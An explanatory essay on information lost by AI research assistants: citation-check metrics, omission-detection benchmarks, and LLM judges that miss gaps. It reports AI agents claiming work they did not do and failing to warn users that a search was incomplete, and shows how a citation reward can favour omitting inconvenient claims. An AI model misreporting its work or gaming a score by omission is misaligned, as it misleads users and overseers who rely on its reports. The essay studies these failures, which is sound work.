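An assistant may find a document without reading it. The Anthropic agent in Sharma and Suchdev's experiment could open web pages but never did, and it wrote all 18 of its reports from what the search results displayed. One question in *DeepSearchQA* concerned the punctuality of American airports. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research Agent went on to other sources and got part of the answer.

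An assistant can read the decisive passage and still fail to use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* traced the evidence through an automated fact-checker, which passes at most eight passages to the model that gives the verdict. In the test with small stores of evidence, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. For 33 of them, the passages given to the model included the complete evidence. The model gave no verdict on 15 of these claims. It gave a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules overturned it.

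One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed the answer to "not enough information". The model was small, with nine billion parameters, and larger ones may make fewer such slips. Still, more searching would not have helped with any of the 33 claims.

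More searching can do harm. After each search, the fact-checker picks the best eight passages from everything it has found so far, so a new passage can displace one that the verdict depends on. Similarly, an assistant with limited space for evidence could find the patent complaint early and then lose it as it continues to search.

### From the evidence to the finished text

The largest measured loss after retrieval happens during writing. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used links between Wikipedia articles to list points that a report on a given subject could cover. Seven models searched the same copy of Wikipedia and wrote reports on 24 research questions. An AI judge then checked how fully each point was covered in the material a model had retrieved and in its report. The reports failed to fully cover 47.0% of the points that the retrieved material had covered fully.

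The models differed widely, with Qwen3.8 Max keeping 65.6% of the points and Qwen3.7 Plus only 36.4%. All seven models lost more of the points that were further from the main subject. In a report on "roguelike" video games, for example, a point one step from the subject is that the genre is named after the 1980 game *Rogue*. A point two steps away is that characters in *Rogue* die permanently, and a point three steps away is that players can avoid this by restoring a saved copy of the game. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the points one step away and 46% of those three steps away.

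These figures don't mean that the reports left out half of what mattered. Nobody assessed whether each point was material, and some points counted as lost may have survived in part. Lack of space also explains some of the loss. When Huang and colleagues set a target of 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by almost half and their overall coverage score fell from 49% to 43%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were about the same length and scored only 38%, so the models also differed in how they used the space. For a buyer, the loss of distant points is the most worrying, because a lawsuit over one component of one product is several steps from "the pump maker" but may decide the price.

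Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, found a similar loss in the investigation of computer break-ins. Agents searched system logs for traces of an attack and wrote reports that cited particular log entries. Proving what the attacker did often takes more than one entry. One may show that a numbered process created a file, and another which program that process belonged to. Let *R* be the number of the attacker's actions that the available logs can prove, *O* the number for which the agent's queries returned sufficient evidence, and *K* the number for which the report cited it. Then

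*K*/*R* = (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*).

Across eleven models, the agents found sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions (*O*/*R*), and their reports cited sufficient evidence for an average of 25.0% (*K*/*R*). The reports therefore cited it for only about 56% of the actions for which the agents had found it. A report can describe an action without citing every entry needed to prove it, so some of this second loss is missing support and not missing content.

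Two reports can also have similar totals but very different omissions. Wang and colleagues repeated the investigations with only the logs from individual computers, without the network logs. Among actions that both sets of logs could prove, the share with sufficient citations fell from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions supported in the original reports lost that support, and newly supported actions offset most of these losses in the total. Some of this turnover may be ordinary variation between runs. In 73% of the losses, the agent's new queries had not returned sufficient evidence, while in the remaining losses they had, but the report did not cite it.

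### Which losses show in the report

The reader of a finished report normally has its text and its list of sources, and can use them to find some of what was lost at the writing stage. If the report cites the patent complaint for a factory's address but omits the $30 million claim, a reader who opens the complaint will see what is missing. The reader may also be able to tell from the list of sources that the report relies mostly on the seller's own documents, but not what other documents would have added.

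If the assistant read the complaint but cited nothing from it, or saw it in the search results but didn't open it, the report contains no trace of it, but a log of the assistant's work might. If the search tool never returned the complaint, it won't be in the log either, although a reader could still notice from the queries that the assistant never searched for lawsuits.

Otherwise the reader depends on the assistant to report that its search was incomplete. In *MExAS*, the two GPT agents did not report this in their final messages in 184 of 200 runs. Opus 5.5 reported that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and reported a more limited shortcoming in 27 others. It had also read far more of the documents, so the agents that read the least were the least likely to warn the user.

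## What spot checks and citation checks measure, and what rewarding them does

An AI research assistant often doesn't warn readers that its search was incomplete, so they tend to judge its report by the citations. They can open a few citations themselves, which is a spot check, or have a program open them all. Developers also compare assistants this way, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes citations as a primary means of measuring whether such reports are factual. A citation check can catch the wrong revenue figure in the pump report but not the missing lawsuit, because it only checks sentences that are in the report.

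### How a citation check works

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, automated the check as follows:

1. A language model goes through the report and lists each statement together with the web address cited for it.
2. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same address, the model keeps only one of them.
3. A program downloads the text of each cited page.
4. An AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output) decides whether the page contains enough evidence for the statement.

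The verdict is either "support" or "not support". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses three verdicts to distinguish a page that contradicts the claim from one that contains too little to support it.

The verdicts yield two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. The citation support rate is the share of the report's claims that their cited sources support. Hirsch and colleagues, like many researchers, call the second score "citation recall", but it doesn't measure how many of the relevant sources the author found.

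The two scores can differ widely if many claims have no citation. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated reports, gives a support rate of 73.8% for all claims and 94.6% for claims with citations. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) recommends dividing by all the material claims in the report, so that a system can't improve its score by leaving claims uncited or making the evidence inaccessible. A system could still improve its score by leaving a claim out of the report.

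Even a perfect score shows only that the cited pages contain what the report attributes to them. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, omits results from Du and colleagues' citation check, explaining that the check does not by itself establish that a source is authoritative or a claim is true. If the pump maker's website says the company faces no significant litigation, a report that repeats this and cites the website will pass.

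Spot checks also start from what the report says. In *CompareDR* (2026), a test for comparing research reports, an AI judge may request one narrow outside check for some of its criteria, tied to an exact passage in the report. The judge's instructions forbid using these checks to look for gaps in coverage and warn that a narrow check does not certify the whole report.

### Raising the score by deleting claims

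Suppose a draft of the pump report makes 20 claims. Eighteen cite one source each, and in 16 cases the source supports the claim. Two of the 20 claims are about the patent suit. One gives the $30 million demand and cites the complaint, which supports it. The other puts the company's chance of losing at one in three and fails the check, because the lawyer's article it cites calls the outcome uncertain but gives no odds.

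| Version of the report | Claims | Claims with a citation | Supported claims | Citation precision | Citation support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 20 | 18 | 16 | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Without the estimate of the odds | 19 | 17 | 16 | 94.1% | 84.2% |
| Without any mention of the suit | 18 | 16 | 15 | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| With the head office's address in place of the suit | 19 | 17 | 16 | 94.1% | 84.2% |
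| Same, without the three other claims that fail | 16 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the doubtful estimate raises both scores. Deleting the suit as well lowers them by less than a percentage point, the same amount as deleting any other supported claim would. Adding the address of the head office reverses that drop. The last version gets full marks without mentioning the suit, and the author could then delete any other claim without lowering the scores, since 15 out of 15 is also 100%.

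The same arithmetic shows when it pays to delete a claim. Suppose a report has *n* claims, *s* of the other *n* − 1 claims are supported, and the remaining claim has a probability *p* of passing the check. Keeping it gives an expected support rate of (*s* + *p*)/*n*, and deleting it gives *s*/(*n* − 1). Deleting is better whenever

*p* < *s*/(*n* − 1),

that is, whenever the claim is less likely to pass than the average of the others. If 95% of the other claims pass, it pays to delete a claim that has a 90% chance. In a due-diligence report, the claims that matter most are often among the least certain, such as whether the company will lose a lawsuit or whether its largest customer will renew. The address of the head office is almost sure to pass.

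Du and colleagues also count the supported statements in each report. Deleting a supported statement always lowers this count, so rewarding the count removes the incentive to write very little. But the count falls by one whether the deleted statement is about the lawsuit or the address, and the easiest way to raise it is to add trivial facts.

### Accurate reports that cover little

Du and colleagues tested 16 systems in 2025. They also had an AI judge score each report's comprehensiveness against a reference report, with 50 meaning that the two were equally good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, at 94.0%, and the lowest comprehensiveness score, at 24.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research was the most comprehensive, at 48.5, with a citation accuracy of 81.4%. This comparison may favor Gemini, because its research assistant also produced the reference reports.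 But citation accuracy predicted comprehensiveness poorly among the other systems too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had similar comprehensiveness scores (39.0 and 37.4) but very different citation accuracy (93.7% and 39.4%).

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured coverage in *ReportBench* by using published literature surveys as answer keys. For each of 100 surveys by academic experts, they had a language model write a research request to which the survey would be the ideal response. They then gave the requests to AI systems and compared the references in the resulting reports with those in the surveys. In July 2025, OpenAI Deep Research found 3.3% of the surveys' references, while 95.8% of its uncited factual statements were correct.

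These two figures exaggerate the contrast. The 95.8% covers only uncited statements, which made up less than a third of the reports' statements. Of the cited statements, 78.9% matched their source. The recall of 3.3% is low partly because the reports had about ten references each, while the surveys had an average of 153. A report whose ten references all appeared in the survey would still have a recall of only 6.5%. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary measure because many of a survey's references support the same or overlapping statements.

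Length only partly explains the low recall. Gemini Deep Research gave about 32 references per report, which was enough to reach 21% recall, but its actual recall was 3.6%. Both products have since changed, so the figures are historical, but they show that a user could have checked every statement in one of these reports without learning how little of the literature it covered.

*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. Wu's audit method, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and checks them for invented facts and wrong attributions. It also measures how many necessary facts from the retrieved evidence appear in the report. Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence while their scores on rubrics (lists of grading criteria) remained stable.

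Wu then replaced the part of the system that writes the report with ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to the sections of an outline, and drafts each section from its list of facts, linking every fact to its source. In three existing systems, this raised the share of necessary facts reported by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 and cut invented claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. For example, a system that had reported 40% of the necessary facts would now report between 48% and 68%.

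So a writer can become both more accurate and more complete, and some of the information lost between the retrieved material and the report could be kept. But ClaimProbe draws the facts it treats as necessary from what the assistant retrieved, so they would not include a lawsuit the assistant never found.

### Accurate summaries that change a decision

A report can also cite the right document and omit the part that matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how often this changes an investment judgment. They took 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss the company's results and 297 transcripts of earnings calls with investors, all from large American companies in 2025. GPT-5.4 mini condensed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

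Two other language models then read either the original or the summary and estimated whether the text pointed to a fall of more than 5% in the share price over the next quarter ("bear"), a rise of more than 5% ("bull") or something in between ("neutral"). Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Lee and colleagues also measured how often the verdict changed when a model reread the original.

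| Source | Verdict changed after rereading the original | Verdict changed after reading the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Earnings calls | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Much of the problem with the filing summaries was that they kept the headline results and dropped the facts needed to interpret them, such as caveats, comparisons and one-off causes. These made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to the filing summaries that had changed a verdict, they restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so more text alone does not explain the improvement. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, where the summaries had kept more of the context.

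On one call, for example, Lockheed Martin's managers discussed Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system. They said the opportunity was fluid and couldn't be quantified yet, and warned that older programs might still cause losses. One summary listed munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A model gave a verdict of "bull" after reading this summary, but a neutral one after reading the transcript. A second summary of the same length kept both the uncertainty and the warning, and the model's verdict stayed neutral.

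The judges were language models, and a changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one, so these results don't show that a quarter of investors who rely on AI summaries make bad decisions. Shortening a text is also not harmful in itself. In a separate test with a commercial forecasting product, ordinary summaries made forecasts of share returns less accurate, but carefully selected summaries made them 8.3% more accurate than the full documents did, by the measure Lee and colleagues used. When they told the model to keep the comparisons and caveats that give each point its meaning, the share of changed verdicts for filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, though the summaries still had 20 bullet points.

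Citation checks can miss this kind of omission because they usually test a claim against the source cited for it, and one supporting passage may be enough. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a stricter check. For each of a report's main conclusions, one AI agent searches all the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a second searches them for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. An AI judge then compares the conclusion with the combined evidence. For example, a paper on the image generator Emu3 reports that it beat an older system, SDXL, in human evaluations, but a table in the same paper gives Emu3 the lower score on another test.

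Singha Roy and colleagues applied this check to seven research systems on four sets of questions. The share of conclusions that were materially stronger or broader than the evidence ranged from about 23% to 93%. One system, GPT Luna 5.6, had opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The researchers suggest that reading so little contributes to the problem, although Luna's conclusions were among the best calibrated of the seven.

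The second agent in this method can find omissions that an ordinary citation check would miss, but it searches only the documents that the report cites. It could find a clause that the pump report overlooked in the complaint, but not a complaint that the report never cited.

### What happens when the score becomes a reward

Developers also use scores to train research assistants. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many reports, a program scores them, and training makes the behavior that produced the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score were the citation support rate alone, training would favor reports that omit claims with a below-average chance of passing. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything, because the score is the same whether a claim is left out for being hard to support or for being unwelcome.

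A human author who does have such an intention faces similar incentives. Suppose an adviser gets paid only if the purchase of the pump maker goes ahead, and the buyer checks 20 of the report's 120 claims at random. If the adviser writes that the company faces no lawsuits, there is a one-in-six chance that the buyer checks that sentence, but if the adviser doesn't mention lawsuits, there is no sentence to check. A citation check can't penalize the omission, though a legal duty to disclose can.

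A developer can weaken this incentive by combining the citation score with one for coverage. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with rubrics based on collected evidence. It tested whether these rubrics reward accuracy by taking reports on 750 questions and making a second version of each, with three to five facts replaced by plausible errors. The rubrics failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 of the 750 pairs, or 6.1%, compared with 99 pairs for rubrics based on the question alone. But the altered reports contained errors rather than omissions, so the test doesn't show how often the reward would detect a missing fact. It may not do so reliably, since Wu found that rubric scores can stay stable while key evidence disappears.

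Hirsch and colleagues raised the citation support rate of an existing research system by about five percentage points without any training, using two simple changes. They told the agent that assembles the final report to avoid information without a citation, and they gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. The first change is sensible if the uncited information is unreliable, but it also excludes true information whose citation was lost earlier in the process. The overall quality of the reports did not decline, but given Wu's results, that is only weak evidence that no important fact was left out.

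### Omissions that researchers have observed

The claim that citation rewards encourage omissions is a prediction based on arithmetic. Researchers have observed AI agents leaving important things out of their reports, but those observations don't show that a citation reward caused the omissions.

In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text, then compared each agent's final report with the record of its work. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of these runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents that overclaimed missed defects the researchers had planted almost twice as often as agents that went through every file.

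Such reports could have several causes. An evaluator might have rewarded claims of success, a risk that Zhang (2026) warns about in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. The models might also have learned from human reports, which seldom list every file the author skipped. To find out whether citation rewards cause omissions, developers could train two copies of the same assistant, one with a citation reward and one without, and count the material facts that each retrieved but left out.

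### Citations and trust

Readers can wrongly conclude from a citation check that a report is complete, even if nobody uses the check for training. A buyer who opens 20 randomly chosen citations and finds them all correct has good evidence about the report's other citations, but the sample contains nothing from documents the author didn't use. It could be indirect evidence of completeness if careful citation usually went with thorough research, but the results from Du and colleagues give little support for this.

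The risk is greater when people read the report instead of its sources. Singha Roy and colleagues write that the typical report reads as authoritative because it is fluent, well organized and densely cited, and that users increasingly treat such reports as substitutes for the literature. Their results show that a report can have many citations and still draw conclusions that go well beyond its sources. To find out whether the citations themselves raise trust, researchers would have to show people the same text with good citations, with bad ones and with none.

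### What citation checks are good for

Citation checks are still useful, because AI systems make claims that their sources don't support and the checks can find them. In *ReportBench*, only 31% of the cited statements by OpenAI's o3 model with search tools matched their sources, compared with 79% for OpenAI Deep Research, which used the same model. Someone who read one report from each might not have noticed the difference. Du and colleagues used a small, inexpensive model to judge the citations, so developers can run the check on thousands of reports.

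The verdicts are imperfect. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences by the type of citation error, if any, and their automated method chose the same category for 76%. People also make mistakes, especially with specialist material. In an experiment in *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level expertise were right only 60.8% of the time when they judged claims of the kind found in AI research reports without assistance.

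Citations also give the reader a place to start searching the sources. *Wyvern* could not compute citation scores for a rival system, WebThinker, because WebThinker's reports contained no citations. A reader of such a report would have to start the research over. If the pump report cites the patent complaint, the buyer's lawyer can open it and then search the court's records for other cases that name the same subsidiary.

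## Whether people and AI reviewers notice that something is missing

A buyer with no time to read the sources could ask an experienced colleague, or another AI model, to check the pump report for gaps. This sometimes works, as when an acquisitions lawyer notices that a report has no section on litigation. But in experiments, both people and AI models often overlooked omissions, and the AI models were much worse at finding missing material than at finding errors.

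### People who see an incomplete list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter on how people perceive risk, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how people react to an incomplete list. The psychologists gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. This one showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh category for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

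Two other groups saw the diagram with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students who saw a shortened diagram should therefore have put the failures from the missing branches under "other".

Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "other" and a total of 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. A group that did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "other". They put only about twice 7.8 there, and assigned most of the remaining failures to the three branches they could see. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, and people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A buyer reading the pump report might likewise give too little weight to risks it doesn't list and too much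 to those it does.

Slovic and his co-authors repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Later, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Expertise doesn't guarantee a good sense of what is missing. Lawyers, for example, have greatly overestimated how many of the relevant documents their searches had found.

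In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of the explanations researchers have proposed for why people overlook causes missing from a diagram. Unlisted causes may not come to mind, people may file them under a listed heading, or people may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. A reader who trusts the author of a professional report could reasonably make the last mistake.

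*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation. People may start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so the number of categories affects the answer. The paper found this bias even among top experts in decision analysis, though knowledge of the subject reduced it. A later replication of a related experiment, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

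Starting from equal shares can't fully explain the students' answers in the car experiment. Someone who started at 25% for "other" and moved part of the way towards 46.8% would end up above 25%, but the students ended up at around 16%. They probably also failed to think of the missing causes. But nobody asked them to name a missing branch, and a student asked "What about the ignition?" might have recognized the gap at once.

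### Physicians who review AI drafts

A test published by Joshua Biro and colleagues in 2025 is closer to the buyer's situation. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, for each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

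Some of the errors were false statements and others were omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compare this test with their own work and note that the physicians caught both kinds at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third. With only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the two rates. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent.

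People notice more omissions in some conditions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from radiology reports. Missing words are easier to notice because they often make a sentence look wrong.

The car experiment and the physicians' test measured different things, but both suggest that a reviewer's lack of objections is weak evidence that a document is complete. The students gave too little weight to what was missing, even after a general warning that the list was incomplete. The physicians missed most of the errors in the finished drafts, whether or not the errors were omissions. If a colleague reads the pump report and has no objections, the buyer has learned little about whether it leaves out a lawsuit.

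### AI models that compare two versions of a text

Language models have particular trouble noticing omissions, at least on some tasks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked them to list exactly what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

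An ordinary program that compares files can easily find what is missing, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of only 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on the number sequences, 87.3% on the poems and 30.9% on the code changes, where no model scored above 40%.

Fu and colleagues tested whether omissions were the problem by having three models look for inserted lines instead of removed ones. On the poems, all three had an F1 score of nearly 99.5% for inserted lines. Their F1 scores for removed lines were 73.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 30.2% for GPT-4.1 mini.

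Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. Each piece of text has a "key", which the model uses to work out whether that piece is relevant to the one it is processing. Attention can pick out an inserted line by its keys but has no keys to pick out when a line has been removed.

They tested this idea by putting a visible marker wherever they had removed something, which improved the models' performance by 35.7% on average. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also showed the models where to look. A reviewer can't use this fix on a real report, because they would have to find the omission before they could mark it.

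Giving models more room to reason before answering improved performance by only 7.9%. They wrote an average of 8,000 extra tokens (words or parts of words), nearly three times the length of the average document, and may have been trying to reconstruct the original. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for a buyer who needs to know whether a due-diligence report omits a single lawsuit. Fu and colleagues think several missing lines in a row are easier to find because a model can copy them out in one stretch.

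These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare two texts better. But a report paraphrases and condenses its sources, so a reviewer has to compare meanings instead of matching lines. Fox and colleagues tested newer models on this harder task in August 2026.

### A test with medical notes

Companies often use an AI judge to check the notes that AI scribes draft. The judge reads the consultation transcript and the note and looks for problems. To test whether such judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes that were complete except for one known gap.

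Existing notes by clinicians were unsuitable. An automated audit of 98 of them from two public collections found material discrepancies between every note and its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the notes to match the list.

They then created 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy with one planted fault. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. The main results use 495 of these pairs, including 293 with omissions.

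Paired discrimination measures how often a judge scores the incomplete copy of a note lower than the complete one. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. In practice a reviewer has only one version of the note, so Fox and colleagues also measured detection, the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of complete notes that it flags. They considered a judge usable only if it flagged at most 10% of complete notes and did clearly better than chance.

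They tested eight versions of the judge. Each version checked either accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, answered with either yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and gave either one answer or eight that a program combined. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, so even the best version was not far above guessing at detecting omissions when it had the complete note for comparison. None of the eight was usable on single notes.

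### Remedies that didn't work

Each of the three choices improved paired discrimination a little, and together they raised it from 0.500 to 0.634. But they mostly changed how readily the judge flagged any note, whether or not it had an omission. When Fox and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer on both accuracy and completeness, the judge flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Asking for a score reduced both rates. Combining eight answers helped least, because a judge that misses a fact once tends to miss it again.

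They also reworded the instructions for a judge that their company uses commercially. Deleting a statement that omissions were not errors did not help. The most useful change was adding an instruction to report important omissions, which raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%, still above the 10% limit.

Next they used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on notes the program had not used. Another gained 0.4 points on unused notes, well within random variation.

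The results for single notes depend partly on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro judging, the version that scored accuracy and completeness a single time detected 19.9% of omissions, with 2.1% false alarms. It was still far better at recognizing added or altered facts than omissions (paired discrimination of 0.961 versus 0.683). Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when AI reviewers checked answer keys.

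### Listing the facts before checking the note

An open question such as "Is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced it with closed checks, each of which asks whether the note contains one named fact. Their step-by-step method works as follows:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
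2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge checks whether the note contains each fact, and a further check looks again for those it marked absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This method detected 24.6% of the omissions, with 2.7% false alarms. It detected 39.7% of the omissions graded critical in the benchmark. Each flag included the missing fact.

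The other successful method used a prompt from an early run of GEPA. The prompt instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. The judge couldn't do this at first because Fox and colleagues had switched off its reasoning and limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, to match what they thought companies would pay for. When they gave it a large reasoning budget with the same prompt and combined three runs, it detected 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms.

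| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, one yes-or-no answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight yes-or-no answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Step-by-step list and check | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
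| List and check in one prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the step-by-step method. But it returned only a score, so a reviewer had to reread the note to find what was missing. The step-by-step method was poor at detecting invented facts, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any true ones. It therefore needs a separate check for accuracy.

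A flag from either method is much more informative than the absence of one. Suppose 40 of 100 notes have an omission like those in the test. The single prompt would flag about 15 of these 40 and about 4 of the 60 complete notes, so roughly four out of five flags would be correct. But about 25 of the 81 unflagged notes would still have an omission. That is about 31%, compared with 40% of all the notes.

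### Why the separate checks matter

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on 151 pairs, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, and its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Paired discrimination reached 0.786 when a judge gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list.

Detection also depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's share, even if it is a serious allergy. With the same verdicts and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, applying a threshold to this share detected 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6%. The F1 score in the ten-document example had a similar weakness because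 it gave the lawsuit no more weight than the loan agreement.

More reasoning helped, but didn't replace the closed checks. Reasoning raised the ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, and a judge with both the list and the reasoning reached 0.699. The gap between omissions and other errors widened, because the judges improved even more at recognizing added and altered facts.

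The step-by-step method might do well by reproducing the answer key, because it starts by listing the facts in a transcript, as Fox and colleagues did when they built the test. They reply that a simpler list-and-check system with different prompts had paired discrimination about as good. In a separate check, their procedure for listing facts recovered 646 of 650 facts that human authors had written down. A physician also sided with the method on all ten notes where its verdict differed from the best ordinary judge's, but the physician was one of the researchers, whose company sells evaluation tools.

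### Agreeing on which facts are critical

The step-by-step method depends on someone deciding which facts are critical, and AI models agree little on this without guidance. When two models graded the importance of the same details, their kappa was only 0.177, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With written grading instructions, two models reached 0.662, but Fox and colleagues also changed the models and some of the details, so the comparison isn't exact.

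Human grading supported the instructions but showed that the top grade, "critical", was uncertain. A clinician from outside the study used the instructions to grade 12 findings, matching the existing grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. The system had flagged ten facts as critical. The physician on the research team graded these without seeing the system's grades and rated only one critical, but accepted six as critical after seeing the system's reasons. All ten were at least important enough to count as supporting.

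A buyer would face the same difficulty with materiality, so it would help to write down what counts before asking an AI reviewer to look for material omissions. The list might include any lawsuit that claims more than a stated sum or could stop sales of a product.

### Facts that appear elsewhere in the text

Both methods failed when the main statement of a fact was missing from a note but the fact was fully restated elsewhere. For example, a doctor may record a finding under "Examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues removed only the main statement from 57 test notes. The step-by-step method flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about as often as it flagged complete notes.

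A closed check tests whether the note contains the fact. In these cases it does, but not where a reader would look for it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading.

These notes still contain the information, so one could argue that a judge is right not to flag them. In 37 of the 61 pairs, the remaining mention was in the assessment and plan, where someone who read the whole note could find it. But a doctor who looks only at the examination findings could miss it. Likewise, the pump report might mention the patent suit in a paragraph about valve design but not under "Legal matters". Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this.

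This kind of repetition also made the test hard to build. In the complete notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

### From one conversation to a data room

The error rates from these constructed notes did not carry over to real ones. Fox and colleagues tried both methods on 261 notes by commercial scribes from their companion study, *One note in three*. A panel had verified an omission in 87 and found no fault in the other 174. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been real omissions, because the panel used a strict standard and real notes leave out more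 facts. Still, a company would have to reset the threshold for its own notes.

False alarms also add up when a report covers a large collection. Suppose the buyer applied the step-by-step method to all 40,000 unused documents in the earlier example, five of which are material, and it performed as well on each document as it did on the constructed notes. It would find about two of the five and raise about 1,080 false alarms, which would take 54 hours to read at three minutes each. The random sample of 18,000 would take 900 hours, though it had a 95% chance of finding at least one material document. At the false-alarm rate for real notes, the buyer would have almost 9,000 documents to read.

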